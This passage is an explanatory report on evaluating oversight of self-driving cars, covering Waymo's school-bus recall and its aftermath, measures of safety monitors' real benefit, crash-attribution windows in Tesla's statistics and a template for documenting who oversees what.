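Engineers can find more errors by sampling heavily from conditions where they suspect the model makes mistakes. Suppose that low sun affects 10,000 of the million buses and that the model misreads 3% of those. A random sample of 200 low-sun buses would contain about six errors. If engineers record how likely each kind of case was to be sampled, they can still estimate the overall error rate by giving more weight to cases that were less likely to be sampled. They also need to keep part of the audit purely random to find problems that nobody suspected.

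Another remedy is to keep the critic separate. A critic that never trains on the primary model's saved cases won't learn their wrong labels, and one with different training data or sensors is less likely to share the primary model's errors. When the critic eventually needs updating, engineers can use independently checked data and test the old and new versions on the same audit sample.

Outside evidence is more independent than either. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* by School Transportation News reports that Austin's school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the system automatically sends suspected violations to the company BusPatrol, whose staff filter them before the district's police decide whether to issue a citation. This process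 doesn't depend on whether the passing car noticed anything.

Coverage is uneven, however. Koopman points out that most reports of Waymo cars passing school buses came from Austin because the buses there have these cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching. The locations of known incidents therefore partly reflect where cameras are installed.

### The school bus recall

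Waymo's attempts to stop its cars from passing school buses show that an edge case can remain a problem after a company has found it, explained it and released a fix. Waymo gave its explanation in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA.

The fault appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. After the change, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on to clear the road.

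An update to one part of the system had therefore caused a failure in another. The car had often already recognised the bus and yielded to it, so a trigger that compared two models' readings of the lamps might not have fired. A test on old cases could have exposed the fault before release, but only if it ran long enough for the car to wait at a bus and then start moving again.

Waymo's monitoring identified a first event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then proceeded while a school bus's stop arm was out. Another Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta the same day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought earlier incidents were likely.

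#### The fix

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing an increase in such events. The company released an update in stages between 5 and 17 November. The software would no longer prioritise clearing the way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus, and the update included other improvements around buses. NHTSA's recall file describes a changed priority rather than a retrained model, so the case is evidence about repairing edge cases in general.

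On 5 December, Waymo announced a recall covering this update, which its cars already had. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did. It refused the Austin district's request to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times. The formal recall report followed on 10 December and covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from the period between 25 September and 14 November.

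Austin ISD had meanwhile counted 19 illegal passings. In a letter to Waymo, it complained that five of them had happened after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout continued until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software, which makes the five incidents weaker evidence against the fix.

That explanation doesn't apply to later incidents. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven school buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, according to School Transportation News. Two or three more violations followed. FOX 7 Austin lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and by mid-January the district's total had reached 24.

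A short test was unlikely to settle the matter. If a car makes 100 independent approaches to a bus without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. Approaches in a car park are also not a random sample of those on a busy road, where other traffic may move past the bus and a remote assistant may have to answer a question.

When engineers group cases by outcome, such as "passed a school bus", they can put failures with different causes together, and fixing one cause may leave the others untouched. In the incident of 12 January, the car correctly stopped for the bus and drove on only after the assistant gave a wrong answer. From the bus, this looked like the earlier failures, but changing the car's priorities couldn't have corrected the assistant's answer.

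#### The query of November 2026

NHTSA opened its recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), which is based on the filing, reports that "a majority" of the incidents identified in the first investigation happened after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

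Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny could not verify this. Even if it is correct, some illegal passes may have gone undetected or uncited, and the period includes the summer holidays.

A majority of the incidents could have come after the fix even if they became less frequent, because much more time has passed since the fix than between the faulty release and the fix. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update was complete and 30 in the next 35 school weeks, 60% came afterwards, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 0.9. Austin's counts suggest a similar improvement. The district's November letter reported an average of 1.5 violations a week, but the total rose by only five over roughly the next eight weeks. However, the numbers are small, and those weeks included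 the winter holidays.

The update may therefore have helped, but it did not end the violations, although Waymo had described it as sufficient. Koopman asks how anyone outside a company can know whether an announced fix has worked. For the buses, people found out from cameras that Waymo didn't own, while its cars stayed in service.

The query was still open on 20 November, when Waymo announced two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. California had already barred Waymo's cars from its freeways, and this time the company stopped freeway driving throughout the United States until it had a remedy.

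## How can one tell whether oversight makes the system safer?

Outsiders could judge Waymo's school bus fix only by counting how often its cars still passed stopped buses. A monitor is even harder to judge, because nobody records the crashes it prevents. Researchers therefore often use an easier measure, the share of the perception model's errors that the monitor detects. But a monitor can detect most errors without making the car safer.

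One reason is that many errors are harmless. Ferreira and colleagues point out that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change what a car does, while missing a pedestrian crossing the road can be catastrophic. A monitor that catches 95 of 100 errors might miss the five dangerous ones. An alarm can also come too late, as in the Tempe crash, and the handover itself can cause harm, as in the school bus incident in Austin.

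### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that compare the whole system with and without its monitor. S is the average safety score over a set of situations, and M is the average mission score, which measures how much of its job the system completes.

safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it

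residual hazard = S with perfect perception − S with the monitor

availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard that existed before anyone installed the monitor.

Suppose a simulated car drives the same 1,000 trips twice, once without a monitor and once with one that stops the car at every alarm. Perception errors occur on 100 of the trips, but only 10 of those errors would cause a crash.

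| Type of trip | Trips | Trips with an alarm | Crashes without monitor | Crashes with monitor | Completed without monitor | Completed with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error that causes a crash | 10 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless error | 90 | 77 | 0 | 1 | 90 | 13 |
| No error | 900 | 45 | 0 | 1 | 900 | 855 |
| Total | 1,000 | 130 | 10 | 7 | 990 | 868 |

The monitor looks good as a detector because it raises an alarm on 85 of the 100 trips with errors and on only 5% of the trips without errors. But of the 10 crashes, it misses two and warns too late for three. Its unnecessary stops also cause two new crashes, in which another car hits the stopped car from behind.

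If a trip scores 1 for safety when it ends without a crash, and 1 for the mission when the car reaches its destination, the results are

- safety gain: 0.993 − 0.990 = 0.003
- residual hazard: 1 − 0.993 = 0.007
- availability cost: 0.990 − 0.868 = 0.122

The monitor detects 85% of the errors but reduces crashes by only 30%. The company loses about 41 completed trips for each crash it avoids. If the 122 unnecessary stops caused six crashes instead of two, there would be more crashes with the monitor than without it.

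A real car can't drive the same trip twice. If two groups of cars each drove 1,000 trips, the difference between 10 crashes in one and 7 in the other could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size, engineers would need almost 15,000 trips in each group. If crashes were a thousand times rarer, they would need about 15 million. This is why most tests of monitors use simulation.

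#### The same monitors scored in two ways

Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor in a simulated street where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The car braked when its detector found a person in a danger zone ahead. The monitor also stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if a detected object appeared out of nowhere. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels.

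They also tested a monitor for drones that have to make an emergency landing. It checked each possible landing site at higher resolution and rejected any that contained a road or building. If no site was left, the drone stopped its motors and came down by parachute where it was.

| Test | What counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Detector errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
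| Pedestrian | Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe sites rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not relevant |
| Drone | Safety of the final landing site | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not relevant |

Measured by detector errors, the pedestrian monitor removed three-quarters of the hazard with little downside. But it prevented only four of eight accidents, and the car spent far less time moving. The experiment exaggerated both the accidents prevented and the driving time lost. The simulated car stopped instantly, which makes accidents easier to prevent, and it never started again after an alarm, which increases the time lost to each false alarm.

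The drone monitor rejected most of the unsafe sites but removed only about a third of the hazard. Rejecting a safe site could make the landing more dangerous, because the drone might have no other safe place to land.

Salvi and colleagues later used the same three measures for their rule-based driving monitor. They calculated the measures from camera images rather than simulated drives, so their results can't show how many crashes the monitor would prevent.

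### How many crashes can a monitor predict?

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) tested a monitor on Apollo, Baidu's driving system, in a simulator. The monitor reads the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software over five consecutive frames (a quarter of a second) and estimates the risk of a collision within the next three seconds. In one scenario, other cars cut in on a highway. In the other, Apollo crosses an intersection that has no protected turn or crossing phase while other cars turn and cross.

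The researchers tried two alarm limits. They also tried counting an alarm only if it lasted three frames in a row. The false-alarm figures below are calculated from the published precision.

| Alarm setting | Highway crashes predicted (of 25) | False alarms on highway (50 crash-free runs) | Intersection crashes predicted (of 99) | False alarms at intersection (33 crash-free runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
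| Low limit | 25 | 42 | 98 | 26 |
| Low limit, three frames | 25 | 39 | 91 | 18 |
| High limit | 21 | 30 | 64 | 4 |
| High limit, three frames | 16 | 19 | 55 | 2 |

With the low limit, the monitor predicted nearly every crash but also raised an alarm in most of the crash-free runs. An alarm that went off in every run would also have caught all 25 highway crashes, with 50 false alarms instead of 42. The high limit worked much better at the intersection, where it still predicted about two-thirds of the crashes with few false alarms.

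With the low limit, the median warning came 4.2 seconds before a highway crash and 2.8 seconds before an intersection crash. A simple rule based on time to collision (the distance to another vehicle divided by the closing speed) gave only 1.1 seconds of warning at the intersection. A car traveling at 35 mph can brake to a stop in about 2.2 seconds, so a 2.8-second warning could be enough for automatic braking. It would rarely be enough for a handover, since drivers take 2.7 seconds on average to begin responding.

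Some of the monitor's first highway warnings may have been false alarms that a crash happened to follow. The monitor had learned to predict crashes within three seconds, but at least half of its first warnings came more than four seconds ahead, when its training labels would have counted the situation as safe. Cheng and colleagues argue against the false-alarm explanation because the monitor still caught all 25 crashes when they required three alarm frames in a row.

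### Does acting on the alarm prevent the crash?

Apollo did not act on these alarms, so the test can't show how many crashes they would have prevented. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which the car brakes to a stop at the first alarm. The alarms come from RiskMonitor, which checks the path that UniAD, a neural network, plans from camera images. The paper compares RiskMonitor with a simple rule that brakes if the car's planned path overlaps the predicted path of another road user.

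| Position of the obstacle | Collisions without monitor | With simple rule | With RiskMonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary ahead | 36.6% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Approaching from the side | 70.0% | 16.8% | 14.8% |
| Approaching head-on | 85.2% | 81.6% | 55.6% |
| Average | 63.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% |

The simple rule achieved most of the improvement, and RiskMonitor's main advantage was in head-on encounters, where more than half the runs still ended in a collision. All the scenarios were designed to be dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic.

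Xiong and colleagues measured false alarms separately, on recordings of real driving. They counted an episode as dangerous if the planned path would have come within a metre of another road user. With one false alarm every two minutes, RiskMonitor detected between 34% and 54% of the dangerous episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The acceptable rate in a usable car might be one an hour, but they had only 50 minutes of test recordings and could not measure a rate that low.

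A good test also has to check whether the timing of the alarm mattered. *Dual Stress* (2026) re-ran 85 simulated crashes with full braking from the moment of the alarm, and the car avoided 82 of them. But braking at almost any moment changes when a vehicle reaches the point of collision, so braking at random times might have avoided many of them too. The paper acknowledges that it has not yet run this comparison.

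None of these tests involved a person. To test a handover, researchers would have to replace the automatic braking with real people's responses, including the slow and wrong ones.

### Why disengagement counts mislead

Companies can count disengagements on public roads without a simulator, but a falling count doesn't necessarily mean the system is getting safer, because the count depends on the driver as well as the software. In an invented example, two fleets use the same software on similar roads, and the software makes 100 dangerous errors in each fleet.

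| | Cautious drivers | Inattentive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the drivers correct | 90 | 40 |
| Unnecessary takeovers | 300 | 20 |
| Total disengagements | 390 | 60 |
| Errors nobody corrects | 10 | 60 |

The second fleet has fewer than a sixth as many disengagements as the first but six times as many uncorrected errors, so its disengagement count is low partly because failures were missed.

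Routes and company policy also change the number of disengagements. A fleet on an empty motorway will usually have fewer than one in a city centre, and a company that tells its drivers to take over near every school will have more than one that lets the car continue. The count can also miss failures in driverless cars. The Waymo car in Austin drove itself throughout, so the incident involved no disengagement.

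Within one company, the trend in takeovers can still be useful if routes, instructions and drivers stay much the same and engineers separate necessary takeovers from the rest.

### Which crashes count against the system?

If a driver takes over and crashes a few seconds later, the system was off at impact but may have caused the crash. Companies and regulators therefore use an attribution window, counting a crash against the system if the system was on at any time in the few seconds before impact.

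In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal challenged how Tesla counts crashes in its safety claims for Full Self-Driving, which requires constant supervision. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Tesla counts crashes in which the system was active within five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. The senators asked NHTSA whether it had evaluated the difference.

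To see how much the choice can matter, suppose a company's cars drive 100 million miles with the system on and the same distance with it off.

| When the crash happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| System on | 60 |
| Up to 5 seconds after it switched off | 10 |
| 5 to 30 seconds after it switched off | 20 |
| Other manual driving | 110 |

With a five-second window, the system has 70 crashes and manual driving has 130, so the system appears to have 46% fewer. With a 30-second window, the figures are 90 and 110, and the advantage shrinks to 18%. The 20 crashes that fall between the two windows change both totals, because the shorter window moves them from the system's total to the total for manual driving.

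Tesla has presented its five-second rule as cautious because it includes crashes in which the driver turned the system off, or it turned itself off, just before impact. This is better than counting only crashes with the system on at impact. But in one of the simulator experiments described earlier, drivers took an average of 8.6 to 15.1 seconds after their first input to finish dealing with a hazard. A badly handled takeover could therefore end in a crash more than five seconds after the system turned off, which Tesla's rule would leave out.

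A 30-second window can instead include crashes that happen for unrelated reasons, since a car at 65 mph travels almost 900 metres in that time. A broad window makes sense for reporting because investigators can decide later what caused each crash, but it isn't necessarily suitable for calculating a crash rate. The fairest solution is to publish results for several windows and review the crashes individually.

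The senators' other objections may matter as much. They say that Tesla compares different kinds of crash outcome, and compares its new vehicles with the whole American fleet, which includes many older cars. They also ask whether Tesla's automatic data collection misses crashes when a car has no connection or the impact damages its communication equipment. Tesla's leaders have used these statistics to claim that cars using the system are "10x safer" and have "85% less crashes". In the example above, changing the window alone would not eliminate an advantage that large, but several biases in the same direction could add up.

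### What a fair test needs

A crash rate measures how the whole system performs, but it can't show whether a good result is due to the monitor, the person or the primary model. An outsider would need at least six kinds of evidence to determine that.

| Evidence | Why it matters | What developers publish |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: miles, roads, weather and traffic | Gives the number of chances to fail | Some mileage, voluntarily |
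| Requests for help | Shows how much the system depends on people | None of the seven companies Markey asked disclosed the frequency |
| Response times, including the slowest | Shows whether help arrives in time | Waymo gives an average of "a matter of seconds", and several companies give network delays |
| Human error rates | Shows how often people make things worse | Waymo measures correctness but hasn't published the rate |
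| Outcomes after handover | Shows whether the intervention helped | Waymo treats its list of incidents involving remote assistance as confidential |
| Audit of cases with no alarm | Finds missed failures | No regular public audit, though cameras on Austin's buses provide some outside evidence |

Markey introduced the AV Safety Data Act in January. The bill would make companies report mileage, unplanned stops and injuries. Those data would cover exposure and some outcomes, but not response times, wrong answers or failures that set off no alarm, unless those failures led to a stop or an injury.

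The comparison also has to be fair. Cars with a new monitor may drive newer routes or carry better-trained staff, so the monitor may not be the reason for a lower crash rate. Engineers can avoid this problem by assigning the monitor to cars at random, just as the Swedish screening trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without software. That trial also counted cancers that doctors found between screenings, which is like auditing cases in which the monitor raised no alarm.

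### Writing down who oversees what

Before anyone can test an oversight arrangement, they need to know what it is. In their 2026 framework, Gaube and colleagues propose a template for documenting it, with three parts:

- The task layer describes the task and its risks, the AI system and its known failures, the people who use it, and the organisation around them.
- The oversight layer describes the purpose of the oversight, the alarms and other tools, the overseers' skills and authority, and the rules they work under.
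- The process describes how overseers monitor the system, assess a risk, decide what to do and intervene.

An organisation fills in the second and third parts separately for real-time, systemic and compliance oversight. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer reviews patient reports and orders staff to retrain a model.

For the school bus, a useful entry would state what a remote assistant can see, whether "can't tell" is a possible answer, and what the car must do if its cameras still detect an extended stop arm after the assistant answers "No". The template also has companies list the ways the oversight tools themselves can fail, and a company that did this carefully might notice that it had no plan for a wrong answer from the assistant.

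Gaube and colleagues tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but not on driving. In the hiring case, it revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave the work to the other. These trials support the claim that the template helps people find gaps in an oversight plan, but they didn't measure whether harm decreased afterwards. The template has a place for measurable results, such as a lower error rate, where a company could enter its safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, along with the number of cases behind each figure.
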